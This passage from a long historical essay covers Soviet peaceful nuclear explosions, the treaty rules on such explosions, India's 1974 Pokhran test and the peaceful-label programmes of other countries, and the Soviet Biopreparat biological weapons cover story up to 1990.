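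The Soviets published no costs for Urtabulak, but American prices allow a rough estimate. At the 15 cents per thousand cubic feet that Heiss used, the escaping gas was worth about $64,000 a day. The AEC's price for a device of this size was about $750,000. Excluding drilling costs, the bomb would have paid for itself if it closed the well twelve days sooner than another method could have. Other methods had already failed for three years, so it was reasonable to bet that the bomb would save that much time.

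Nordyke acknowledges that conventional techniques then available in the United States might have closed all four wells, which weakens the case for using nuclear explosions. If so, the bombs partly replaced foreign equipment and skill that the Soviet Union could perhaps have bought. American officials had little interest in copying the method. When someone suggested it for a runaway well decades later, they worried that an explosion might destroy the well without sealing it, and one senior official said, "It's crazy", according to Nautilus' *How Nuclear Explosions Were Used to Save the Environment*.

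### Waste, ore and coal

Two explosions in Bashkiria in 1973 and 1974 shattered rock more than a mile down so that factories could pump waste into it. By 1993, one site had taken in more than 23 million cubic meters of waste from a soda factory. The other took refinery waste that would have clogged an ordinary disposal well, and that site's monitors found no waste in the water layers above. Nordyke calls this a highly successful use and finds it curious that nobody repeated it. Cleaning up the waste at the factories would have been safer, and the planners themselves saw the wells as a temporary measure until that was possible.

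On the Kola Peninsula, explosions in 1972 and 1984 broke up more than 1.5 million tons of phosphate ore. Miners had removed about 396,000 tons by 1990, but in 1994 there was still no road to haul the ore away. The country presumably did not need it urgently.

In 1979, scientists set off a small nuclear device in a Ukrainian coal mine to relieve pressure in the rock and prevent deadly bursts of gas. They reported that bursts became much rarer nearby, but the mine's director later said the explosion had brought essentially no benefit. The organizers had not told local people about the explosion, and no other mine tried the method.

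### Leaks and lasting contamination

Almost all of the explosions, except those meant to dig craters, were supposed to keep their radioactivity underground. Five released some soon after detonation, and radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites in all, mostly when crews drilled back into the cavities or put them to industrial use. In September 1971, gas leaked around the hole drilled for Globus-1, a seismic explosion about 20 miles from the town of Kineshma in central Russia. Nordyke describes the leak as minor and reports that radiation there is back at or near the natural level.

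Kraton-3, a seismic explosion in Yakutia, Siberia, on 24 August 1978, was much worse. Work on the hole had melted the surrounding permafrost, so the plug failed, and steam and radioactive material burst out. The cloud covered 80 workers, according to The Moscow Times' *The Soviets Conducted Dozens of 'Peaceful' Nuclear Explosions* (2025), and instruments could detect the fallout more than 90 miles away. In 2023 the physicist and antinuclear campaigner Andrei Ozharovsky found dead trees still standing for more than a mile in one direction. In some places he measured radiation 6 to 17 times the normal level for the forest.

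In the same region in 1974, the Crystal explosion was supposed to make a dam for waste from a diamond mine. It released a radioactive cloud near the settlement of Udachny, and there is no evidence that the dam ever served its purpose. In 2006 the mining company Alrosa buried the site under a mound of gravel about three stories high. Residents learned of the accidents only about 15 years after they happened. Some blame the explosions for cancers, but nobody has established a link, and the authorities have not done the studies that could confirm or rule one out.

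Even explosions that did not leak at the time can release contamination later. *Review of Soviet Peaceful Underground Nuclear Explosions (UNEs)* (2026) identifies underground water as the main reason that contamination reaches the surface. The sites therefore need monitoring for a very long time, but The Moscow Times reports that most of the potentially dangerous ones have no legal owner.

### Was any of it better than the alternatives?

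Nordyke concludes that seismic sounding and oil extraction appear to have brought more benefit than cost, with minimal risk to the public, and that closing gas wells was a valuable use. He had spent years on Plowshare and depended on the Russian ministry's figures, so he may have been inclined to favor the technology. But he also reports the flooded cavities, the oil that was refused and the possible weapons tests, and says that only a small fraction of the data is public.

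The Russian biologist Alexei Yablokov, a prominent critic of the nuclear industry, held that every use had a non-nuclear alternative. This is easy to believe for most uses. Machines can dig reservoirs, chemical explosives can break ore, and companies in other countries make storage cavities by dissolving salt with water. But an alternative can be slower, more expensive or less effective. Conventional methods had failed at Urtabulak, and no chemical explosion in the Soviet surveys gave a comparable picture of the mantle. Yablokov's point shows that B_alt was rarely zero, but not that it was as large as B.

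For most of the program, one can say roughly what it produced, but there is too little cost data to judge whether it was worth doing. Officials valued the extra production at Neva at 100 million rubles, and the savings from the two waste sites at 170 to 270 million. Neither estimate comes with the price of the explosives, and the cost of guarding more than 100 sites indefinitely is also missing. Even full accounts might not show what the resources were worth in other uses, because the Soviet state set prices.

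The dozens of explosions that ministries ordered are weak evidence that the program had a net benefit. Repeated orders suggest that the Ministry of Geology and the gas industry found the explosions useful. But a ministry can want something that does the country more harm than good, particularly if it does not pay the full price of the device and the fallout lands on people who have no say in the decision.

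### Why the Soviet program went further

American gas companies had to find buyers for slightly radioactive gas, publish a risk assessment, and face lawsuits and eventually Colorado voters, but Soviet planners faced none of these constraints. The ministry that built the explosives also promoted their use and reported on their safety, and its customers were other ministries. The program was secret, and the few articles that appeared in the 1970s did not reveal the number or location of the explosions. People living nearby could hardly object to explosions they did not know about, and there was no independent court to hear any objections.

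Outside experts could not check the work either. In 1989 the US Congress's technology office published a detailed review of how well American underground tests had contained their radioactivity. The Soviet counterpart, *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001), appeared ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved, under a contract with the U.S. Geological Survey.

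Secrecy was only one reason. The Soviet Union also had huge new gas fields far from any city, and perhaps fewer good conventional tools. Its planners also chose uses that Plowshare had barely tried. An explosion for seismic surveying makes no product that customers could refuse to buy, and condensate stored in a salt cavity attracts much less attention than gas burned in a kitchen stove.

Even so, the Soviet program ran into some of the same limits. It never extracted oil or gas with nuclear explosives on an industrial scale. Nordyke thinks this was probably because it would have taken a great many explosions to noticeably affect national output, and because people resisted any product with added radioactivity. James Schlesinger, who became head of the AEC in 1971, had recognized that peaceful explosions could matter economically only if there were very many of them, and that each would leave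 another radioactive site near somebody's home.

The last Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion took place on 6 September 1988. The government stopped testing nuclear weapons the following year and apparently applied the same moratorium to its industrial program.

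## 1963 to 1996: Treaty exemptions for peaceful explosions and India's 1974 test

While American and Soviet engineers looked for uses for nuclear explosives, their governments were negotiating treaties to limit nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. The negotiators of each treaty had to decide whether peaceful explosions could continue and how to verify that they were peaceful.

### Why nobody could check the purpose

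A nuclear weapon and a peaceful nuclear explosive need the same plutonium or enriched uranium and much the same mechanism to detonate it. A peaceful device might be cleaner, or slimmer to fit down a drill hole, but both have to be rugged, and they cover the same range of yields. American officials saw "no essential distinction" between the two technologies, according to the U.S. Department of State's official account of a 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions.

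Inspecting the inside of a device would have revealed secrets without showing whether its purpose was peaceful, because an inspector would have found a working bomb either way. Barletta reports that in early test-ban talks, Soviet negotiators demanded to see the blueprints and the inside of any peaceful device. The AEC could have agreed to this only for obsolete designs, but those produced more fallout, and Plowshare needed the newest and cleanest ones.

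A successful peaceful explosion also shows that the device works, which is much of what a country wants to learn from its first weapons test. Negotiators who wanted to exempt peaceful explosions therefore had to base the exemption on something outsiders could observe, such as where the fallout went, who owned the device or how large the explosion was.

### 1963: Debris across borders

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with a separate article to allow peaceful explosions. Soviet negotiators rejected this article, arguing that a country could use it to evade the ban. In *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*, Bechhoefer (1973), a former State Department official, doubts that this was their main reason and thinks they mostly wanted to avoid the legal difficulty of drafting an exception, which could have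 delayed the treaty for a long time.

Without the article on peaceful explosions, the American negotiators saw that a treaty banning only weapons tests would let a country set off a bomb in the air and call it peaceful. They therefore extended the ban to "any other nuclear explosion". Underground explosions stayed legal for any purpose unless they caused "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible.

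Other countries could check this rule, at least roughly, by sampling the air. The rule hardly affected gas extraction, but it threatened plans to blast harbors and canals, because any explosion that opens a crater releases some radioactivity. It also favored large countries, since debris from central Siberia might settle before reaching a border, while debris from Panama almost certainly would not.

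Teller told the Senate that the treaty would effectively end Plowshare. President Kennedy promised senators that the United States would pursue Plowshare within the treaty and seek international permission for peaceful explosions once they became useful. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, supported the treaty and thought Plowshare could continue under it. The AEC expected cleaner explosives and better digging techniques, and interpreted the treaty's rule on debris liberally. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later overruled the AEC, concluding that releasing any radioactive particles would violate the treaty.

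The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Seaborg's testimony had persuaded several important senators. It was sincere but turned out to be wrong, and he later regretted it. A claim about peaceful benefits had helped to pass an arms control treaty that then hindered those benefits.

Enforcement was looser than the treaty's wording. Both countries' underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material, and Bechhoefer infers that the two governments had agreed to overlook "technical violations" because both may have committed them.

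### 1967 and 1968: Latin America and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which since 1967 has banned nuclear weapons from Latin America, contains a much broader exemption. Article 18 allows member states to "carry out explosions of nuclear devices for peaceful purposes", even with devices similar to those in weapons. They must also comply with Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon partly by whether its characteristics suit it to war. If every nuclear explosive is suited to war, members cannot build one, and Article 18 covers only explosions that a nuclear power carries out for them. If the owner's intention counts, a member can legally build what amounts to a bomb. Brazil insisted that it had a right to build peaceful explosives, and it could cite the treaty's wording in support.

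The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) avoided this ambiguity. It barred member countries without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose. In return, Article V promised them the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". The nuclear powers were to provide these benefits without discrimination, charging as little as possible for the devices and nothing for research and development. A nuclear power would bring the device, set it off under international observation and keep its design secret.

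Under Article V, a country could have the benefits of a peaceful explosion, such as a canal, harbor or gas well, without owning the explosive. A government that wanted only those benefits gave up little by accepting these terms. If it insisted on building its own device, it wanted something else as well, though this could have been independence from foreign suppliers rather than a weapon.

The promise seemed valuable partly because of the sea-level canal. Bechhoefer writes that when President Johnson announced the canal study, he did not mention that nuclear digging would probably violate the 1963 treaty. Bechhoefer calls the episode "foreign policy by trauma" and says it led other countries to expect benefits that were years away. He also quotes a study that found that people connected with the AEC and its contractors were hopeful about the economics, while people who worked on arms control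 were less so.

Article V helped sustain interest in peaceful explosions after the American program had begun to fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities, held five conferences on them in Vienna between 1970 and 1976. The participants included India, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Pakistan. In 1975, a year after India's test, the NPT's members reaffirmed Article V's promise. No nuclear power ever carried out an explosion for another country under Article V. In 1979 the IAEA's board ruled that the agency's assistance for peaceful uses would not cover developing or testing nuclear explosives.

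### 1976: Limits on size and place

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The limit did not apply to peaceful explosions, so either country could have tested a larger weapon by calling it an excavation project. Negotiators spent 18 months on a second treaty to close this gap. They looked for a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without any military benefit and found none, according to *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a 1976 U.S. briefing for allies.

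The treaty they signed in May 1976 therefore set the same limit for peaceful explosions. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists bans "any individual explosion having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons". Several charges fired together could total up to 1,500 kilotons. According to the telegram, the other side's observers had more rights at larger explosions.

| Planned total yield | What the other side could do |
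|---|---|
| Under 100 kt | Study written data and distant seismic signals, without sending observers |
| 100 to 150 kt | Send observers to check the geology, if both governments agreed they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kt, in a group | Measure each charge's yield on site from the speed of its shock wave |
| 500 to 1,500 kt, in a group | Also install seismometers to detect a hidden extra explosion |

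The negotiators also classified explosions by location, treating any explosion at a weapons test site as a weapons test and requiring any explosion elsewhere to be peaceful. Testing a new explosive did not count as a "peaceful application", even if the explosive was meant for digging, so it had to be done at a weapons test site.

These limits ruled out the nuclear canal as Livermore had designed it in 1970. Its largest single charges would have been 20 times the limit, and its largest salvos at least seven times. Smaller excavations remained possible in principle. The protocol that finally came into force set a minimum depth in meters of 30 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4), with the same exponent Nordyke had found for craters. A charge the size of Sedan's could have been buried at 118 meters, compared with Sedan's actual depth of about 194 meters, but the 1963 rule on debris still applied.

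The treaty came into force only in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion, so no observer ever used these rights. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Barletta quotes, argued that the treaty may have done harm by lending respectability to countries that sought weapons under a peaceful label. But it was also the first agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted on-site observers on its territory. The exemption for peaceful explosions gave the Soviet government a reason to accept inspection, which a limit on weapons tests alone had not done.

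### 1996: China's request

During negotiations for a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions, China asked for an exemption for peaceful ones. In December 1995, engineers at a meeting in Beijing had proposed using nuclear explosives to dig a canal from the Brahmaputra River to China's dry northwest. Chinese diplomats said that veterans of the American and Soviet programs had convinced Chinese scientists that such explosions were useful. The diplomats had a reason to credit foreign experts, because their demand was unpopular, but the idea did come from those programs. Barletta writes that the demand delayed the treaty and nearly kept China out of it.

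The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. To satisfy China, the negotiators added a review conference ten years after the treaty comes into force. If any member asks, the conference must "consider the possibility" of permitting underground peaceful explosions. It can recommend an amendment only by consensus, and the amendment must rule out any military benefit. The treaty has not come into force, so the ten-year period has not begun.

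The 1976 treaty allowed peaceful explosions within specific limits. The 1996 treaty bans them until their supporters convince every member at a conference to allow them. Supporters must also solve the problem that the negotiators of 1976 could not. China gave up an exemption it could have used immediately in return for the right to raise the subject later.

### The Canadian reactor and the American heavy water

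India joined the 1963 test ban, which allowed contained underground explosions, but refused to sign the NPT. Its ambassador V. C. Trivedi said in 1967 that countries could tolerate a "nuclear weapon apartheid" but not "an atomic apartheid" in their economic development, as Priyanjali Malik recounts in The Wire. But India had promised its foreign suppliers to use their technology peacefully.

Canada had given India a research reactor, CIRUS, on condition that India use it and its products "for peaceful purposes only", according to an article by Abraham and Ramana in the Indian magazine Frontline. In 1956 the United States agreed to supply heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Such a reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium. Both agreements predated the IAEA, and neither provided for strong inspections.

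The agreements also did not settle whether an explosion could be peaceful. In 1970 American officials told India that they would not count an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever its purpose. India did not accept this interpretation, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department telegram from the day of the test. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had given India a similar warning.

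The United States had promoted nuclear explosions as a peaceful use of atomic energy for more than a decade, which made its position harder to defend when it told India that they could not be peaceful. American officials could reply that the NPT reserved peaceful explosions for countries that already had the bomb, but India had rejected the NPT for making that distinction.

### How India came to test

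On 4 October 1964 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, said that India could build an atomic bomb within 18 months of deciding to. China tested its first bomb less than two weeks later. On 27 November Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament that Bhabha had convinced him that "nuclear devices" would be useful for digging tunnels and clearing mountains.

After Bhabha died in 1966, his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, resisted calls for a test, arguing that a single device would not defend the country and that the money was needed for development. After Sarabhai's death in late 1971, the nuclear establishment raised the idea again. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the scientists to build the device on 7 September 1972, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001). In early 1974 she approved the test over the objections of two close advisers,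 who feared its economic and political consequences. She said India "required such a demonstration".

The device exploded on 18 May 1974, 107 meters beneath the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. Indian officials claimed a yield of 12 kilotons, but American intelligence reportedly estimated 4 to 6, according to FAS's *First Nuclear Test at Pokhran in 1974*. All India Radio announced a nuclear explosion "for peaceful purposes". Homi Sethna, who had succeeded Sarabhai, told reporters that the plutonium "was produced in India", according to Dawn's *Indian nuclear test*. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who worked on the device, also said that India had received no plutonium from abroad, in an interview for The Week's *India spied on none, stole from none for its nuclear technology* (2024). Both statements are true in a narrow sense, but the plutonium was very probably made in the Canadian reactor, which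 used American heavy water.

### Was the peaceful purpose a cover?

Raja Ramanna, who led the team, defended the label for years. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna* (1987), he called the explosion an "experiment" and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had praised such explosions highly. He said that papers calling them uneconomic appeared only after India's test. In fact, in 1970 the American canal commission had advised against relying on nuclear digging, and the GAO had published a discouraging review of the gas tests a month before Pokhran. But the Soviet program was still expanding, so an Indian scientist could reasonably have thought that peaceful explosions might prove economic.

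In October 1997 Ramanna told an Indian news agency, "The Pokhran test was a bomb", and added that it was "not all that peaceful". The following May, when India tested weapons openly, the government, in a Press Information Bureau statement, still called the 1974 explosion an "experiment".

Ramanna's admission is strong evidence, but it does not show what everyone involved intended. In 1974 Nordyke, of Livermore, examined the technical data and found India's arrangement "strikingly similar" to a Livermore drawing for breaking up ore underground. According to Barletta, Nordyke concluded that all the available evidence pointed to a peaceful use. The resemblance proves little, because a team that wanted its bomb to look peaceful would also have copied a Livermore drawing. Chidambaram had gone to Colorado to watch the Rulison gas test and had attended the Vienna conferences, so the team knew the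 civilian work well, which would have been useful for either an honest program or a cover story.

Few private papers exist that might settle the question. Ramanna said in a documentary that the planners had avoided writing down their decisions, and the government that replaced Gandhi's in 1977 looked for files and found none. India's later conduct is mixed evidence. Hafeez (2024), in *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*, notes that India has never tried to use a nuclear device for digging or mining. But Gandhi stopped discussion of weapons and further tests after 1974, which would be odd if she had wanted an arsenal right away.

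Accounts of India's motive for the 1974 test vary. Anil Kakodkar, a young scientist on the project, mentioned both worldwide interest in peaceful explosions and the American aircraft carrier sent to intimidate India during its 1971 war with Pakistan, according to StratNews Global's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Of May 1974 Was Triggered By Strategic, Scientific Calculations*. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* describes papers from the prime minister's office that show concern about China in the 1960s. In 1972, American intelligence analysts ranked prestige as the main motive. By 1974 the civilian purpose was probably at least partly a cover, though India may have wanted to display its national ability and keep the option of building weapons later, rather than having a plan to build them.

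### What followed the test

Canada immediately ended nuclear cooperation, which halted work on two power plants. Soviet suppliers stepped in with fuel and equipment, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). But India still lost much of the foreign help its civilian program had relied on. The explosion never led to a tunnel or a mine, and it set back India's production of nuclear electricity.

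The supplier countries, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London and in 1978 published common rules for nuclear exports. They had learned from CIRUS that a buyer could define "peaceful" for itself, so they now controlled the sale of listed items and required inspections. Ramanna complained that the restrictions covered ordinary equipment such as pumps and heat exchangers, and said they "smacked a little bit of colonialism". He conceded that the restrictions had delayed many reactors but denied that they had really hampered the program.

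Pakistan's weapons program began before India's test. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided in early 1972 to seek a bomb, and Gandhi may have learned of this before she approved the test. The explosion probably made the Pakistani program more urgent.

### Supporters and opponents of weapons in the same program

Barletta used declassified documents, other scholars' research, and interviews with Brazilian, Indian and American officials to trace how the idea of peaceful explosions spread to Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa. He called the dates below suggestive rather than definitive.

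| Country | Work on peaceful explosives | Weapons production |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1964 to 1974 | From the 1980s |
| Australia | 1962 to 1970 | None |
| South Africa | 1969 to 1978 | 1979 to 1991 |
| Brazil | 1978 to 1986 | None |

His main finding is that the idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion was useful because it was ambiguous. People who wanted a bomb and people who opposed one could work on the same device, each believing that it served their own purpose. The work could therefore begin before they had settled whether to build weapons.

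In Australia, peaceful nuclear explosives attracted interest both for building harbors and as a route to weapons. In January 1969, the Australian and American governments announced a study of using them to blast a harbor at Cape Keraudren, for which Livermore had considered five 200-kiloton charges. The governments dropped the project two months later because it was not financially viable. That year, the head of Australia's atomic energy commission said that nuclear explosives would allow a future government to acquire weapons "with the minimum delay".

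South Africa is the clearest example of such a coalition. In 1971 a minister approved research on a nuclear explosive for mining, and in 1974 the prime minister approved building the device and a test site. Barletta relies on the political scientist Peter Liberman, who interviewed participants and found that the government had kept the armed forces out of the project. The peaceful purpose had also helped some scientists overcome moral objections. The first devices were too large and heavy for an aircraft to carry.

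South African officials said the program changed from peaceful explosives to weapons in 1977 or 1978. But F. W. de Klerk, the president who revealed the program, said the government had decided to build a deterrent as early as 1974, and an American intelligence report from 1983 dated the decision to 1973. Scientists recalling the program in the 1990s had an obvious reason to remember its start as peaceful. If the earlier dates are right, the stated peaceful purpose was a cover for several years.

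Brazil's foreign minister said in the late 1960s that the country would not make nuclear arms but might need explosives to "repair the geography". In the 1980s the air force drilled a shaft at a base in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. When the air force asked to test a device in late 1984, President João Figueiredo ordered a legal and political review. The reviewers concluded that a test would violate the spirit of the Tlatelolco treaty, though not the letter, and Figueiredo refused. President Fernando Collor renounced peaceful explosions at the United Nations in 1990.

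### Would the programs have gone ahead without the label?

Barletta argues that the peaceful label brought India and South Africa substantially closer to nuclear weapons. He thinks that without it India's program might have stalled and Indira Gandhi might never have approved a test, though he acknowledges that such judgments are uncertain.

These four cases are not enough to show how much the "peaceful" label mattered in general. All four countries used it, but only two built weapons, so the label was not sufficient to produce a weapons program. It was not necessary either, because Israel and Pakistan built weapons without claiming to need them for construction. Measuring the label's effect would require comparing countries that adopted the idea with similar countries that did not, and there are too few of either to do this well.

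India would probably have continued work on a device without the peaceful label. China had the bomb, India had a plant to extract plutonium, and Bhabha was promoting weapons before Shastri spoke of using nuclear explosions to dig tunnels. The advisers who opposed the 1974 test worried about its costs, which the label did little to reduce. But without the label, a test would have openly broken India's promises to Canada and the United States. It would also have openly violated the policy of Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, who had pledged never to use atomic energy for evil purposes. The label probably affected when and how India tested more than whether it developed the ability to test.

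The argument is stronger for South Africa, if the program's participants can be trusted. They had no military customer and learned some of what they needed from Livermore's published data. Liberman believes that without Livermore's promotion of peaceful explosions, South Africa might never have started its explosives program and would have been less eager to build weapons later. However, South Africa was also learning to enrich uranium, which would have given it the material for a bomb whatever it called the explosives program.

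Describing nuclear explosions as peaceful kept that option open for years in Australia and Brazil, but it was not enough to overcome an unfavorable cost estimate, a president's refusal or, in Australia's case, NPT membership.

### The defense of Atoms for Peace

Barletta also blames Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's broader program of nuclear aid, for spreading technology and creating nuclear agencies abroad that wanted more of it. He notes a reply from Lawrence Scheinman, a scholar of nuclear policy, that the program also produced the IAEA, its inspections and a shared expectation that countries would accept them. Without these, Scheinman argues, nuclear technology might have spread even further and with fewer controls. American officials had believed in 1953 that other countries would get the technology anyway, so the program should be compared with a world in which they got it from suppliers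 who set no conditions.

The later history of Australia and Brazil supports this reply. Australia signed an inspection agreement in 1974 that covered weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices". In the early 1990s Brazil opened nuclear sites it had kept secret. India's test supports both sides, because the material came from a reactor supplied as peaceful aid, but the supply agreements predated the inspection system. The reply works better for reactors than for explosives, because inspectors can measure how much plutonium a reactor makes and track where it goes. Scheinman himself wrote that the promotion of peaceful explosions had opened a "nuclear Pandora's Box".

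## 1972 to 2001: Biological weapons work under peaceful and defensive labels

Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion even if the country that set it off called it peaceful, but scientists can develop biological weapons inside a building that looks like a vaccine factory. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work is legal nevertheless depends on its purpose, as it had for nuclear explosions under some treaties.

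### What the treaty permits

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example by making vaccines. The article also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

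The treaty needed such an exemption because people who make and test vaccines often have to handle dangerous microbes. But Article I specifies no amounts and does not mention research. Britain's 1969 draft would have banned research aimed at producing weapons. American and Soviet diplomats removed that ban, along with provisions for on-site inspection, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). The treaty therefore has no inspectorate. Members can use its procedures to have a suspected violation investigated. By 2004, the United States had said that thirteen countries had offensive programs, but it had never used those procedures.

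Even inspectors might have struggled to tell offensive research from defensive research. Leitenberg studied the problem in 1970. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* gives the answer as "perhaps", depending largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole program. Leitenberg later admitted that this was circular. Nixon's order allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defense required it. When a legal scholar objected in 1984 that only intent separated the two kinds of research, a Pentagon official replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to develop.

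### How the Soviet program expanded

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Its leaders approved a huge expansion around the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The documents behind that decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies heavily on interviews with scientists from the program, who were not senior enough to see how the leadership made the decision.

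Most of these scientists thought the most influential advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics was far behind the West's because the government had suppressed it until 1964 in favor of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He may never have said this, but several scientists said that he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and funding.

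If they were right, Ovchinnikov promised a weapon to get money for biology, whereas the American weapons scientists who promoted Plowshare had promised civilian benefits, which helped them defend nuclear testing. The Soviet state then presented the weapons work to the world as civilian biology.

Distrust of Nixon's decision also helped the program's supporters. KGB officers told Soviet scientists that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. American agencies had spread the same story through a double agent until mid-1971, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. In the Soviet version, the Americans had moved their weapons work into universities and private companies, much as the Soviet government was about to do with its own.

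### Biopreparat

A top-secret order of 1971 called for creating Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization. A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) dates Biopreparat's formation and funding to 1973 and 1974.

Biopreparat's stated business was civilian biotechnology and drugs, but it mainly developed biological weapons, partly through genetic engineering, and prepared to produce them. A general ran it, and the Ministry of Defense was one of the bodies that ultimately controlled it. Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of its 52 sites.

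Rimmington (2021), in *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, puts Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000, while Davis puts it at 50,000 or more. Davis counts about another 15,000 people at the military's own laboratories, which continued to operate alongside Biopreparat. The staff figures may differ partly because Rimmington and Davis count different sites, since Biopreparat's network included workshops and garages as well as laboratories.

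The Soviet program also had at least seven or eight factories that were meant to start producing weapons agents if a major war seemed likely. A search for stockpiles could have missed much of this capacity, because a factory can make civilian products until it is told to switch. Politburo papers show that from November 1986, officials discussed destroying the existing stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program. They evidently thought the program would still be useful without the stockpiles.

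### Why the civilian story was believable

Some of Biopreparat's civilian work was real. By the mid-1980s it was a major producer of civilian drugs, according to the bookseller Ark's description of Rimmington's history, *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*. This is compatible with Davis's low percentage, because even 15 percent of such a large organization could produce a lot of medicine.

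Biopreparat's real products made its cover harder to expose. A drug industry and a weapons program both need microbiologists, production equipment and secure laboratories, so Biopreparat could give outsiders a true but incomplete explanation for having them. In the 1980s, Iraq similarly equipped a weapons factory partly from nominally civilian facilities such as vaccine plants.

Experts could disagree about a project's purpose even after they knew what the organization was for. Scientists at Vector, a Soviet virology institute in Siberia, said they had altered a virus to make a better vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said the vaccine was a cover story for weapons research. American military scientists had done very similar work to develop vaccines. Leitenberg thought the dispute could not be settled from the two accounts alone, although the Soviet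 Union had undoubtedly run an offensive program.

The medicines were a separable benefit, because a country can make drugs without developing weapons. The weapons program may even have held Soviet medicine back. Davis notes that it recruited a generation of scientists whose counterparts elsewhere were building up the drug industry and academic biology. But if Ovchinnikov was right that the party would not pay for medicine alone, some of the civilian research might not have been funded without the weapons program. Even then, the dependence would have been financial, because making the drugs did not require weapons research.

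Tests could disprove Plowshare's forecasts of what a nuclear crater for a harbor would cost or how much gas a well would produce, but a better estimate of Biopreparat's medical benefits would not have exposed its deception. Biopreparat could have met every civilian production target and still been a cover for weapons. Outsiders needed to know what else its laboratories were doing, and they had to rely on an accident and on defectors to find out.

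### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The city had a military microbiology facility, and American intelligence agencies concluded that anthrax had escaped from it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that had some plausibility because anthrax occurred naturally in the area. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass published an article called "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of using the deaths to speed up the arms race, as the National Security Archive recounts.

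Contaminated meat would have sickened people wherever it was sold, while an airborne release would have sickened people downwind. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, Meselson and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the facility.

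Scientists published this strong evidence only fifteen years after the deaths. At the time, the outbreak raised suspicion but changed few minds. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official still described any threat from biological weapons as "nebulous".

### Defections, visits and Yeltsin's admission

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and began to describe the whole system. Soviet officials knew he could reveal their secrets. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of internal papers that show how they responded.

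A memo from December 1989 records a decision to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. In January the Foreign Ministry suggested telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. The Soviet Union had falsely denied for years that it had ever had biological weapons, and Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that the proposal would contradict those denials. The Foreign Ministry gave way within a day.

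The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to Gorbachev as well as to foreigners. But according to Leitenberg, Gorbachev knew enough to understand that the program existed and was illegal, and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for the American secretary of state still included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

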